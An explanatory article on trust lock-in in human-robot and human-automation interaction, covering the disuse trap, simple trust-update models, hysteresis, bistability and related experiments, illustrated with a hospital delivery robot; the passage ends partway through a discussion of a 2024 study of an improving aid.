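# Trust lock-in and the disuse trap: when trust decides whether a robot can earn trust

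## Trust, reliance and who decides the robot's mode

Trust lock-in can arise when people let a robot act on its own only if they trust it. Their trust then determines how much the robot works unaided, and therefore how much evidence anyone sees of its performance. When trust is low, people keep the robot under manual control and don't see what a capable robot can do. When trust is high, they let the robot work alone and check on it less, so a faulty robot can keep failing without anyone noticing. The control mode is locked in when the robot's true performance can no longer change it, because the evidence that would change it is never produced or goes unnoticed. Lock-in at low trust is called the disuse trap, and lock-in at high trust is called high-trust lock-in.

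The problem belongs to human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, and the mistakes behind it are older than today's robots. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See from the University of Iowa, begins with several examples. When an automated navigation system malfunctioned on the cruise ship Royal Majesty, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators made the opposite mistake and rejected automated controllers, which undermined the benefits the controllers could have brought. Such mistakes become lock-in when they also cut off the information that would correct them. Neither case is lock-in by itself, since people can misjudge a machine once and correct themselves the following week.

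Suppose a hospital delivery robot carries medicines and laboratory samples between the basement and the wards. In autonomous mode, it plans its route, calls the lift and brings the load to the nurses' station by itself. In manual mode, an operator in a control room steers it with a joystick over a video link. A manual delivery therefore tests the operator's driving and gives almost no information about how the robot would have managed alone.

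### Trust is an attitude, reliance an act

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, either a person or a machine, will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. The hospital worker's situation fits this definition reasonably well, because she wants the blood sample to arrive in time, cannot be sure it will, and is held responsible if it does not. Mathematical models usually reduce this attitude to a number between 0 and 1.

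Reliance is the worker's behaviour, in this case letting the robot make the delivery. Earlier writers had often failed to distinguish it from trust, which some defined as a willingness to be vulnerable and others as the vulnerable state itself. Lee and See separate the two with a scheme from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. In this scheme, trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour. The distinction matters in practice because workload, time pressure and much else also affect reliance, and anyone who counts reliance as trust will mistake their effects for trust.

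A worker's trust in the robot can differ from her reliance on it. At the hospital, a day-shift worker thinks highly of the robot but steers it by hand, because setting up an autonomous run takes two minutes and she has one. Her night-shift colleague thinks poorly of it but sends it off alone, because three wards are calling at once. An observer who inferred trust from the robot's mode would be wrong about both workers.

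Recent work suggests that such mismatches are common. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), seventeen US Army aviators ran four simulated cockpit tasks at once and could hand any of them to automation whenever they liked. They completed a questionnaire on their general readiness to trust technology beforehand, and another on their trust in this particular automation after each five-minute trial. Neither score predicted how long they left the automation on. The task and their workload mattered more. They handed over tracking and resource management on their own initiative more often than communications or system monitoring, and they accepted an on-screen prompt to switch the automation on more often when their workload rose. With only seventeen people and short trials, the study is weak evidence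 that no link exists. Still, Patton and Wickens (2024) reached a similar view after reviewing the literature in *The relationship of trust and dependence*. The average correlation across people between trust and dependence, their word for reliance, was quite low, and in experiments that varied the automation's reliability, trust ratings rose twice as fast as dependence.

This finding is a problem for any account in which lock-in depends on trust, though perhaps a smaller one than it seems. A correlation across people compares different workers, whereas lock-in requires a link between trust and mode within one worker over time. That link could be strong even if workers differ widely in how much trust they need before they let go of the joystick. The finding does rule out trust as the only thing that sets the mode.

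The other main influence here is self-confidence, the operator's belief in their own ability to do the task by hand. According to Lee and See, operators with high self-confidence and low trust lean towards manual control, and operators with low self-confidence lean towards the automatic controller. Workers are comparing the robot with themselves, so the same robot, with the same record, may look worth using to a new recruit who keeps clipping door frames and pointless to a veteran who never does. Lee and See cite a study of a car navigation aid in which the aid's errors reduced trust and use more among drivers in a city they knew than among drivers in an unfamiliar one. In another experiment they cite, the experimenters built the automation from the participants' own behaviour, so it performed exactly as well as they did, but the participants still had more confidence in themselves.

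### Disuse and misuse

The terms for bad reliance also get their meaning from comparison with the manual alternative. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley described four ways people deal with automation. Use means that operators voluntarily turn automation on or off. Misuse is overreliance, which can appear as monitoring failures or biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse, and they name false alarms as a common cause. Abuse means that designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effects on the people who work with it, which can encourage both misuse and disuse.

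*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) provides a benchmark for "over" and "under". Disuse is failing to rely on an aid when relying on it would bring the greater gain or the smaller loss, and misuse is relying on it when ignoring it would be better by the same measure. If a robot completes 90% of its deliveries on its own, a worker who steers it and completes only 80% is Disusing it. If she would complete 99% by steering, relying on the robot is misuse, assuming her time has no value.

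Dzindolet and colleagues also describe experiments that show how persistent disuse can be. Students looked at about 200 slides of terrain, each for three-quarters of a second, and judged whether a camouflaged soldier was in the picture. They saw a computer routine's verdict only after giving each answer. At the end, they chose whether to be rewarded for their own decisions or the routine's on ten randomly chosen slides, and could earn fifty cents in cafeteria coupons for each correct one. Of those who had learned that the routine had done far better than they had, 81% still chose their own decisions. In one of these experiments, 23% of the participants explained their choice by saying that they trusted the routine less than themselves.

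This is disuse but not a disuse trap, because the students overrode evidence they had, whereas an operator in the trap lacks the evidence. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) traces bad reliance to three sources: operators may not recognise that they can choose between automated and manual control, may misjudge how well one of the options would serve them, or may knowingly take the worse one. Lock-in mainly concerns misjudgement that the operator's own choice of mode keeps in place. Better information could correct a worker's misjudgement, but it would have done little for most of the students.

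### Two ways of setting the mode

Autonomy allocation is the decision about whether the robot acts alone or under manual control. In the older research, the operator makes this decision. The standard laboratory version, described by Dzindolet and colleagues, is a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant that Lee and Moray built in the early 1990s. Participants ran the plant for two hours a day over three days. They could switch each of its three subsystems between manual and automatic control at any time, and one subsystem failed occasionally in either mode. After each session, they rated their trust in the automation and their confidence in their own manual control. The hospital worker makes the same kind of choice between the joystick and the "go" button.

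The robot can also set its own mode. In *Trust-Preserved Human-Robot Shared Autonomy enabled by Bayesian Relational Event Modeling*, Li and Zhang (2023) programmed simulated rescue robots to estimate how much their human partner trusted them and to adjust their own autonomy accordingly. The partner communicates with the robots only through short commands, such as a request for a robot's status or an order to go to a certain building. Li and Zhang assign each kind of message a rate that trust, among other factors, can raise or lower. They use practice runs to estimate how trust affects a particular person's messages, for example whether higher trust goes with fewer status requests. During the mission, the software applies Bayes' rule to the logged messages to calculate a probability distribution over the person's current trust.

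In this system, a robot's autonomy level is 1 − α, where α is the probability that it obeys an instruction that conflicts with its own plan. A robot at level 0.1 therefore obeys such instructions nine times in ten. The simplest rule makes the autonomy level proportional to estimated trust. Li and Zhang think this rule is too passive. They warn that when trust is low, the result may be disuse or micromanagement, and the team never gets the full benefit of the robots' abilities. In their version, the robots match their autonomy to trust while relations are stable, but at the start of a mission or after a breach of trust they also try to build trust, for instance by explaining a decision.

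Sixteen students played the rescue game with this version and with a baseline. With the full version, they avoided the fatal gas explosion in nearly every trial, significantly more often than with the baseline, and sent fewer commands. All sixteen preferred it. In the baseline, each robot kept a fixed autonomy level based on the trust the student had reported after practice, so the gain could have come from tracking trust, from the explanations, or from both. The fixed level also meant that a robot that made a poor first impression had little autonomy in every later trial, however well it did.

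The two arrangements go wrong in different ways. When a worker picks the mode herself, her choice depends on her workload and her opinion of her own driving as well as her trust, and she may try the robot one quiet afternoon out of curiosity. A robot that only matches its autonomy to her estimated trust doesn't allow for such trials. The estimate can also be wrong. If she asks for the robot's position because a nurse wants to know, and the software counts the question as distrust, the robot will defer to her more than she wanted.

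### Once round the loop

Trust and the robot's behaviour affect each other, whoever sets the mode. This loop is central to Lee and See's model. In the hospital, it starts when the worker watches a delivery arrive, reads the status display, or hears from a colleague that the robot got stuck in the lift on Tuesday. She uses this information to form beliefs about what the robot can do, and those beliefs shape her trust. Whether she then intends to use the robot depends on her trust, her self-confidence, her workload, the risk she sees and the effort of setting up an autonomous run. If she does intend to use it, has time and has configured the run correctly, her intention becomes reliance. The robot makes the delivery, and the result gives her new information.

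Lee and See make two observations about this circle. First, an operator who does not trust a system is unlikely to use it and so may learn little about its capabilities, which makes trust unlikely to grow. An unused robot produces no successes for the worker to see. Second, operators may monitor a highly trusted system less often, so their trust can keep growing despite occasional faults because they may not be watching when the faults occur.

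How far the first observation applies depends on the kind of automation. Lee and See contrast systems that gather information with systems that carry out actions. A worker can ignore a device that highlights possible targets on a display and still see whether it was right, but she can watch an automatic pump controller work only if she lets it control the pump. The delivery robot is of the second kind. Its evidence is mode-dependent, because the operator can observe how well it delivers alone only while it is delivering alone. Even for systems of this kind, Lee and See write of "limited information" rather than none. The operator also learns about the robot through reputation and gossip, whether or not she presses the button.

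The circle can magnify small differences in initial trust. Lee and See suggest that a slight difference in two people's predisposition to trust might lead one to engage the automation and the other to take manual control, after which the first person's trust may rise substantially while the second's declines. As an invented example, suppose the robot completes 95 of every 100 deliveries when it works alone, and both hospital workers have a switching threshold of 0.5, the level of trust at which control passes from one mode to the other. The day worker starts at 0.52 and the night worker at 0.48. She sends the robot out, sees nearly every delivery arrive, and is soon well above the threshold. He steers the robot himself, and nothing on his shift changes his trust, so he keeps steering even though his trust hasn't fallen. After a month they hold opposite opinions of the same robot, and neither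 has seen anything at work that contradicts their own.

Lee and See offer this as a possibility. They show the circle in a diagram of boxes and arrows and give no equation for it as a whole, so their account doesn't specify how large the first difference must be or how long the split would last. The split could end through what they call exploratory behaviour. Operators sometimes knowingly accept worse performance for a while to learn how the automation behaves. One night of this would give the night worker his first evidence about the robot's own driving.

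## When a trust loop becomes locked

The night worker, whose trust started just under the switching threshold, will keep steering as long as three premises hold. First, he lets the robot drive itself only when his trust is at or above the threshold. Second, he gets evidence of how well it drives itself only while it is doing so. Third, his trust changes only in response to evidence. Together these lock the loop, because below the threshold he gets no evidence, and without evidence his trust stays the same.

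While trust is below the threshold, the robot's ability does not affect how long it stays in manual mode. A robot that would complete 99% of its deliveries stays there for the same reason, and for just as long, as one that would complete 30%. It also does not matter whether trust is low because of bad luck in the first week or because the user is cautious by temperament.

### What happens when a premise fails

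Suppose the hospital rules that the first delivery of every shift is autonomous, whatever the worker thinks of the robot. The mode of that delivery would no longer depend on his trust. He would see one autonomous delivery a day, and his trust could change again. The experiment behind a well-known model of reliance had a similar rule. In *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators’ Reliance on Automation*, Gao and Lee (2006) adapted a mathematical theory of how preferences build up before a choice, and compared their model with data from 24 people running a simulated juice plant similar to Lee and Moray's. Every four-minute trial began in automatic mode, and participants could switch it off at any time. They therefore always had a chance to see the automation at work, and Gao and Lee modelled the evidence as available in either mode. A disuse trap could hardly outlast a trial in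 this experiment, because the next trial would start in automatic mode again.

In ordinary work, a heavy workload sometimes makes a distrustful worker send the robot off anyway. Each time this happens, the worker gets a little evidence about the robot that they would not otherwise have.

The worker might instead get evidence about the robot even while he steers it himself. His screen could show the route the robot would have chosen, and he could compare it with his own. He would learn about the robot's planning, but not whether it can get itself into a crowded lift. His trust in its planning could recover while his doubts about its other abilities remained.

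Trust might also change without new evidence from the robot. People tend to respond more slowly to warning systems after false alarms, but in an experiment that Lee and See describe, gossip that understated the false-alarm rate counteracted this slowing. Even false gossip can therefore free a worker from the trap, but it could as easily put him there. Trust can also drift in manual mode, as in Gao and Lee's model, where beliefs move back towards their starting point when there is no fresh information.

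### A minimal model

A small model shows how a capable robot ends up in the trap. Let T be the operator's trust, between 0 and 1, and let autonomy be on whenever T is at least 0.6. While it is on, T moves a fifth of the way to 1 after a success and a fifth of the way to 0 after a failure:

- after a success, T becomes 0.8T + 0.2
- after a failure, T becomes 0.8T
- in manual mode, T stays put

Suppose a robot succeeds at 90% of its tasks and its operator's trust starts at 0.7. If the first task fails, which happens one time in ten, trust drops to 0.56 and the robot is locked out. If the first task succeeds and the second fails, trust rises to 0.76 and then falls to 0.608, and the robot keeps its autonomy because trust is still 0.008 above the threshold. The same two outcomes in the opposite order would have locked the robot out.

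Three failures in a row bring even full trust down to 0.512, which is below the threshold. A robot that fails 10% of the time will eventually fail three times in a row, so lockout is certain. The average wait is 10 tasks for a single failure, (10 + 1)/0.1 = 110 for two in a row, and (110 + 1)/0.1 = 1,110 for three. The last figure is an upper limit on the average time to lockout. The actual average is much lower because shorter or more scattered runs of failures are often enough. Two in a row cause lockout whenever trust is below 0.9375, and even from full trust, the sequence failure, success, failure, success, failure ends at 0.590. Starting from a trust of 0.7, the model gives an average of roughly 140 tasks. At twenty deliveries a shift, this robot would be back under joystick control in about a week.

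Eventual lock-in matters much less for a better robot, even though it is still certain. If the robot succeeds 99% of the time, the upper limit rises to about a million tasks. The risk of lock-in is highest on the first task, when one failure is still enough to cause it.

The lock lasts only because the robot cannot succeed while autonomy is off. A single success at T = 0.56 would raise trust to 0.648 and switch autonomy back on, so any of the leaks described above would probably end the lock.

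The model has no high-trust lock-in. A robot that fails half the time takes an average of 14 tasks to fail three times in a row, and then the operator takes over. The operator would keep a faulty robot running only if they missed failures, which can happen when trust reduces monitoring.

Lee and See report a time-series analysis in which trust responded to faults much as the updating rule predicts, with the largest effect at once and a diminishing effect afterwards. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) gives a fuller description, based on several experiments, in which trust rises after successes and falls after failures, failures have the stronger influence, and an average person's trust stabilises over repeated interactions with the same automation. The minimal model only partly captures the stronger influence of failures. At T = 0.7 a failure lowers trust by 0.14 and a success raises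 it by 0.06, but only because there is more room below 0.7 than above it.

More flexible models let trust respond differently to good and bad performance. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (Williams, Chapman and colleagues, 2025) fitted one to data from 51 people who supervised a simulated search for survivors. In the minimal model, a stronger reaction to failure makes lockout much quicker. If each failure moved trust three-tenths of the way to 0, any two failures in a row would lock the robot out, and the upper limit would fall from 1,110 tasks to 110.

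Stabilisation makes lockout less likely. Under the minimal rule, trust never stabilises, so a failure near full trust lowers it by 0.2 on the thousandth delivery just as on the tenth. Lockout is certain only because failures keep having this effect.

### An operator who remembers everything

Another operator's trust is the share of the robot's past autonomous deliveries that succeeded. She tries the robot once, then keeps using it as long as that share is at least 60%. With the same robot, which succeeds 90% of the time, she has about a 20% chance of ever locking it out. Nearly all of this risk comes from the first two deliveries. The first fails 10% of the time, and a success followed by a failure, which leaves the share at one half, adds another 9%. If she starts with a favourable opinion that counts as seven successes in ten earlier deliveries, the chance falls to about 1.4%.

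Each new outcome moves her average less than the one before, so a good record protects the robot more as it grows longer. After 90 successes in 100 deliveries, it would take 51 consecutive failures to bring the share below 60%. The operator in the minimal model would have given up after three at most. For the averaging operator, lockout is possible but not certain, and it would probably happen early. Consistent with this, Lee and See report that initially unreliable automation earns less trust and reliance even after it improves, and that trust is more resilient when reliability starts high and then declines.

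Her patience also means that if the robot breaks down completely after those 100 deliveries, she will sit through 51 failures before she takes the joystick. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, describe the general tradeoff. People and organisations that repeat what has worked are biased against options that at first look worse than they are. Slower adaptation weakens this bias, but it also makes them more likely to persist with options that really are poor.

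They named this bias the hot stove effect. It can arise even when people keep looking. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) gives an example in which a learner samples an option whose true average payoff is zero. The learner takes two observations, then ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. Afterwards, 58.7% of such learners have a negative average, because those who start badly collect little new evidence to offset it. Denrell proves that the bias also arises for learners who give a fixed weight to the latest outcome, which is the rule in the minimal model. But his learners always take at least one more observation, and for those who average, the bias disappears as observations accumulate. Likewise, a worker who uses a distrusted robot less often may underrate it for a long time, but he is not locked in.

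### Conditions that look like a lock

An operator who won't hand over control may be in one of several situations, which need different remedies. More evidence would help an operator whose trust is slow to build, but it can't help if none reaches the operator. The table gives one test for each situation.

| Situation | What is going on | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Absorbing state | The process cannot leave once it has entered | Improve the robot, intervene in nothing else, and see whether the mode ever changes |
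| Bistability | Two outcomes are stable under the same conditions | Start identical set-ups at high and low trust, let both settle, then nudge each slightly and see whether it returns |
| Inertia | Trust lags behind evidence that is still arriving | Keep good evidence coming and see whether trust catches up |
| Hysteresis | The operator leaves autonomy at one point and resumes it at another | Lower and raise the robot's reliability very slowly, with its performance visible throughout, and compare the switching points |
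| Justified non-use | The robot is worse than the manual alternative | Run it on a sample of tasks regardless of trust and compare the results |

In the minimal model, every level of trust below 0.6 is an absorbing state. If the robot sometimes fails, manual mode is the only permanent outcome, because autonomy can last a long time but eventually ends. The model is therefore not bistable, even though after a month one worker may be relying on the robot while another steers it. A robot that never failed would have two permanent outcomes, depending on whether trust started above or below the threshold, but manual mode would still fail the nudge test. If something moved trust from 0.56 to 0.58, it would stay at 0.58, because nothing in the model would return it to 0.56.

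True bistability involves such a pull. Biswas (2026), in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, gives an equation for a population whose members either accept an AI's answers unchecked or take more care. Let u be the share who accept unchecked, s the strength of the social pull from seeing others do so, c the advantage of being careful, and θ how decisively people choose the better-looking option. The share settles where

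u = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ(su − c))).

There are two stable solutions only if θs is greater than 4 and c lies within a certain interval. With θ = 10, s = 0.6 and c = 0.3, for example, the share of the population that accepts answers unchecked can settle at about 7% or about 93%. The share falls to the lower level if it starts just under one half and rises to the higher level if it starts just over one half.

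Biswas then looked for the same pattern in a fuller simulation of 400 users who differed in ability and learned from experience. As the social pull increased, the share who checked the AI's answers fell smoothly from 29% to 0.2%. At every setting, runs ended in the same place whether they started with low or high trust, even when users chose three times as decisively, so there was no bistability. Biswas attributes this to differences between users, chance in a finite population, and the way the advantage of being careful changes as people learn. An equation with two stable solutions is therefore weak evidence that a real group of operators would have two stable states.

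Other models do produce two stable outcomes. *The partial adoption trap* (2026) describes a tipping point in the uptake of AI in health care. The population drifts to partial adoption if the share of genuine adopters is below a certain level, and to full adoption if it is above. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, find two stable combinations of human skill and reliance on AI. In both models, the split can occur even if evidence keeps arriving.

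Inertia is easier to recognise if one watches for long enough. In Gao and Lee's model, current trust is a weighted mix of the previous trust and the latest belief about the automation, plus some random variation. They weighted the two equally, following an earlier study of similar tasks, so a fault lowers trust over several steps and a repair raises it over several more. *Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction* (2021) reports the same pattern in people, whose trust dropped sharply when the automation became unreliable and rose gradually once it worked well again. Some participants' trust, however, stayed low throughout the study, even after they had experienced highly reliable operation. They would look like operators in a disuse trap, but they had seen the evidence and still didn't trust the automation, so showing them more of it would probably do little.

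Lee and See define hysteresis as a delayed response that depends on the direction of change. Gao and Lee model it by subtracting self-confidence from trust and applying two thresholds to the difference. An operator in automatic mode switches to manual when the difference falls below −θ, and switches back only when it rises above +θ. (This θ is unrelated to Biswas's.) Between the thresholds, the operator stays in the current mode. A θ of 0.27 matched the plant data well. With θ at zero, the simulated operators switched modes constantly, unlike the real ones. At 0.7, their first choice became permanent. A wide enough gap between the thresholds can therefore keep an operator in one mode even when plenty of evidence is available.

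*Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems* (2021) cites an experiment by Desai and colleagues in which people could switch a robot between fully autonomous and assisted navigation. They waited longer to return to autonomy after its reliability improved than they had waited to leave it. This could reflect separate thresholds for leaving and returning, inertia, or a lack of evidence, since someone who has left autonomous mode may not notice that it has improved. Varying the robot's reliability slowly, with its performance always visible, would help to separate the three explanations. It would give people time to adjust their trust and evidence on which to base it, so any remaining gap would point to separate thresholds.

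In justified non-use, unlike the other cases, nothing has gone wrong. If the robot completes half its deliveries and the worker completes 95%, he should steer, but he can still be in an absorbing state. Suppose engineers repair the robot over the weekend so that it completes 99%. If his trust stands at 0.4 and all three premises hold, he still steers on Monday, and a refusal that was right on Friday has become disuse. Comparing the robot with the worker shows whether the present mode is right, but not whether he would switch if the other mode became better.

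### Falling trust that recovers

A loop in which falling trust causes trust to fall further can look like a trap. *Human-Machine Bidirectional Trust-Aware Analysis and Design for Human-Led Truck Platooning* (Li, Yu and Lu, 2026) models such a loop between a human truck driver and an autonomous truck that follows. The model tracks the driver's trust in the follower and the follower's running estimate of how reliably the human drives. The paper also calls this estimate trust, though it is only a computed score. Both values lie between 0 and 1.

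The follower sets its distance by its score for the driver. At a score of 1 it keeps one second behind, about 28 metres at 100 km/h, and at a score of 0 it would keep 1.5 seconds behind. The driver expects a gap of about 1.1 seconds on average and marks the follower down by the square of the relative difference between the actual and expected gaps. A driver who trusts the follower more drives more smoothly, which raises the follower's score. At every step, each new score is four-fifths of the old score plus one-fifth of the latest observation, the same fractions as in the minimal model.

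Li and colleagues forced the driving quality down to 0.3 for half a second to start a downward spiral. The follower's score fell to about 0.3 and the gap widened to 37 or 38 metres. The driver found this gap excessive and trusted the follower less, which in the model worsens the driving and lowers the score further. Yet trust and the score both climbed back towards their old levels once the disturbance ended. The simulated run lasts three seconds, so it can't show how quickly real drivers regain trust, which surely takes longer.

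Trust recovers because the driver can see the gap at every moment, however little he trusts the truck behind him. The evidence also stays fairly good, because even if the follower's score were 0, a driver with average expectations would give the gap a mark of 0.74, and his trust would move towards that value. With the published settings and no random variation, the equations have a single resting point, where the driver's trust is about 0.985. Li and colleagues leave possible low-trust steady states to future work.

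If the follower were more timid and could back off to three times the minimum gap instead of one and a half times, the same equations would be bistable, with one stable resting point near full trust and another with the driver's trust at zero. At the zero-trust point, the driver would still be watching the gap at every step, and what he saw would keep confirming his low opinion. Since he would not be missing evidence, the remedy would be to change how the follower behaves.

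A disuse trap would need a different change, such as letting the driver uncouple the follower and hand it to another human driver whenever his trust fell below 0.6. He would then have no autonomous following to judge, so his trust would stay where it was when he uncoupled the follower.

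## How low trust keeps a robot in manual mode

In the minimal model, trust stops changing once the operator switches to manual control. But a real operator's opinion of a machine may weaken or strengthen while the machine sits idle. Gao and Lee's 2006 model allows for this by updating the operator's belief about the automation with one rule when its performance is visible and another when it is hidden. Trust and the choice of mode depend on that belief. The model can therefore be used to work out what happens when engineers repair a machine that nobody is using.

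### From belief to the choice of mode

The operator holds two beliefs, one about how well the automation can do the job and one about how well they can do it themselves. While the automation's performance is visible, the belief about it moves part of the way towards the truth at every step:

new belief = old belief + (true capability − old belief) / b₁

The number b₁, which is at least 1, represents how clearly the display conveys performance, with lower values meaning a clearer display. At b₁ = 1, belief immediately matches the truth. At b₁ = 100, Gao and Lee's simulated operators could barely sense a gradual change. For their juice plant, Gao and Lee set b₁ to 2 when the plant made sounds that reflected its state and to 10 when participants heard only meaningless noise.

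While the performance is hidden, belief slides back towards the opinion the operator held before ever using the automation:

new belief = old belief + (starting belief − old belief) / b₀

At b₀ = 1, the operator returns to the starting belief at once, and larger values slow the return. Gao and Lee used 50, so the gap between the present belief and the starting one shrinks by a fiftieth at each step and halves in about 34 steps.

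The same two rules apply to the operator's belief about their own manual ability. The rest of the model produces inertia and hysteresis. At each step, trust is the average of its previous value and the latest belief about the automation, plus random variation. Self-confidence is updated in the same way from the operator's belief about their manual ability. The operator's preference for automatic control is trust minus self-confidence. They take over when it falls below −0.27 and hand control back when it rises above 0.27.

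Preference for automatic control is the operator's trust in the machine minus their confidence in their own ability, so an operator can stop using a machine they trust as much as ever because they have become better at the work themselves. The choice is also close to all or nothing. Gao and Lee fitted an S-shaped curve to their simulated operators, in which the chance of using automatic control is about 11% when trust is 0.5 below self-confidence, 61% when the two are equal and 95% when trust is 0.5 above.

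### What an operator can see from manual mode

Gao and Lee call automation mode-dependent if operators can judge it only while it is in use, as with the delivery robot. Automation is mode-independent if its performance is visible whether or not anyone relies on it. For example, an air traffic controller can watch a radar's performance even while ignoring what it reports. In the model, the two types differ in which of the two belief rules applies in manual mode.

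Gao and Lee ran the same sequence of events with mode-independent and mode-dependent automation. The automation did better than the operator until it developed faults, then did worse, and finally returned to normal, while manual ability stayed the same. The two groups of simulated operators behaved alike until the repair, and many in both groups then stayed in manual mode for a while out of inertia. Those with mode-independent automation went back to it because they could see that it had recovered, but most of those with mode-dependent automation kept working by hand because they had no way to find out.

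An example with Gao and Lee's settings and invented capabilities shows how large the difference can be. Capability, belief, trust and self-confidence are on a scale from 0 to 1, b₁ is 2, and random variation is left out for now. The automation's capability is normally 0.9, the operator's belief and trust have settled at the same value, and self-confidence stays at 0.5. A fault then cuts capability to 0.1. Over the next five steps, belief drops to 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.125, while trust falls more slowly, to 0.70, 0.50, 0.35, 0.25 and 0.19. On the fifth step, preference reaches −0.31 and the operator takes over. Engineers fix the fault at the same moment.

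If the operator can see the automation from manual mode, belief rises as fast as it fell, and automatic control resumes five steps after the repair. If the operator can't see it, belief only moves slowly back towards its starting level. For an operator who began with a belief of 0.9, automatic control takes 90 steps to resume.

The repair does not affect the 90-step delay. An operator in manual mode learns nothing new about the automation and returns to it only because their memory fades, so they would return at the same moment if the engineers had never fixed the machine. If the fault were still there, they would see it within a few steps and switch back to manual. Forgetting in effect gives the machine a new trial every so often, and a repaired machine passes it.

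That only works if the first opinion was a good one. Suppose another operator started with a belief of only 0.3. The work began in automatic mode, so this operator saw how good the automation was and came to trust it, until the same fault made them switch to manual control. Belief then drifts back to 0.3, and preference settles at −0.2, well short of the 0.27 needed for a return. Without random variation, this operator never goes back. With the amount of variation that Gao and Lee's threshold implies, preference would be high enough on only about one step in 500. The same variation would usually bring the more favourable operator back sooner than 90 steps. In this model, a disuse trap is therefore hard to escape only for people who doubted the automation before they had used it. Gao and Lee gave their own simulated operators a starting bias of 0.3 in favour of automation, so the lockout in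 their simulation was presumably one of the easier ones to escape.

### Why a good fit does not test the trap

Gao and Lee modelled the behaviour of 24 people who ran the plant through faults in automatic and in manual control, which grew larger from trial to trial. Some people heard the informative sounds and others the noise, and half met the automatic faults first. Over 28 trials, 100 simulated operators reproduced 74% to 79% of the variance in the real operators' reliance on automation, depending on the condition. Gao and Lee chose the model's settings partly by searching for values that fitted these data well, so the match is less impressive than if they had predicted the results beforehand.

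It also has almost no bearing on lockout. Every trial began in automatic mode, so Gao and Lee treated the automation as mode-independent and did not apply the rule by which belief in an unseen automation fades. They treated manual control as the hidden mode, since participants could judge their own skill only by taking over. Even for manual control, the data provide little evidence about how people forget. Setting b₀ to 50 instead of 1 improved the fit by five points in one of the four conditions and not at all in the other three. Gao and Lee ran the simulation with the repair afterwards, without participants, so they simulated the trap but did not test it.

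One of their checks shows that, in the model, a mistaken first opinion persists when it concerns the mode the operator isn't using. When they gave the simulated operators a strong initial bias against automation, the fit in one condition was still 75%, because the automation could correct the bias at the start of each trial. When they instead gave the operators a very low opinion of their own manual skill, the fit fell to 29%, because the operators seldom took over and so seldom learned that they were more capable than they thought. The actual participants evidently did not behave like that.

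### Pumps that failed

Gao and Lee thought their distinction might explain a conflict between earlier experiments. In two of them, people went back to automation without delay after it recovered. In another, one of those Lee and Moray ran on their simulated pasteurisation plant, trust in an automatic pump controller never fully recovered. According to *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, a pump in that experiment responded inaccurately on trials 26 and 40 of 60. Trust rose a little while the pump was reliable and fell a lot after each fault.

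Lee and See suggest that operators' trust may have failed to recover fully in part because they found it hard to observe the controller after switching to manual. Trust may instead have still been recovering, but too slowly to detect, since there were only 13 trials between the faults and 20 after the second. In either case, trust did recover partway, and nobody has shown from this result that operators were stuck in manual mode because they lacked evidence about the controller.

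Lee and See report that a fault in one automatic controller did not lower trust in similar controllers that worked independently of it. The disuse trap could therefore affect just one function. The hospital worker might let the robot plan its routes and navigate corridors, but take the joystick at every lift because the robot once got stuck in one. Lifts would then be the only part of the job where the worker couldn't see how well the robot performs.

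*Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) reported four experiments with the plant. In the second, trust, self-confidence and each operator's standing bias together explained 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in how much operators used automatic control. This link is much stronger than the weak correlations Patton and Wickens found across people, but Lee followed the same operators over time and allowed for each one's bias. The third experiment repeated the result with different faults and linked the biases to operators' general attitudes to automation. An operator who starts the job with a negative attitude to automation corresponds to the one in the example who started at 0.3.

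In Lee's fourth experiment, operators checked automation they distrusted more often than automation they trusted. This extra checking should work against the disuse trap by helping operators notice when a machine has improved, but only if the machine is running and they can observe what it does.

*Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process* (Lee and Moray, 1992) gives a more direct sign that people stick to manual control. Operators switched to manual when faults made automatic control of the plant impossible, but very few switched to automatic when disturbances spoiled their manual control. They kept controlling the plant manually even when this led to a catastrophic failure.

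These operators could see that they were performing badly. In Gao and Lee's terms, their self-confidence should have dropped and their preference for automation should have risen. Perhaps that preference did rise, but not past the threshold. People in a crisis may also not want to hand control to a machine they haven't been watching. Either way, a failure in manual mode may not be enough to make an operator leave it. This finding seems at odds with the bias towards automatic control that Gao and Lee saw in data from the same kind of plant. The starting mode may explain the difference, since their participants had to act to leave automatic control and these operators had to act to return to it.

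### An aid that improved while trust in it fell

Software that learns from experience improves gradually, whereas a repaired pump improves all at once. Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues studied this slower kind of recovery in an experiment published in *Human Factors* in 2024. Participants judged whether panels of small squares, split 51 to 49 between blue and orange, contained more blue or more orange. An automated aid gave its recommendation first. The panel then appeared for 1.2 seconds, and the participant answered with the recommendation still on the screen.

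For 53 participants, the aid's accuracy rose by 10 percentage points every 50 trials, from chance (50%) in the first 50 to 100% in the last 50 of the 300 trials. Every ten trials, participants rated how far they could trust the aid on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers had warned them that its accuracy might vary, but never told them whether the aid's answers or their own were correct.

Trust fell steadily as the aid improved. According to the Cognitive and Motor Performance Lab at Dalhousie University, where the work took place, trust kept falling even after the aid had become perfect. In a second group of 45, the aid went from perfect to useless, and trust first held up and then declined, roughly as one would expect.

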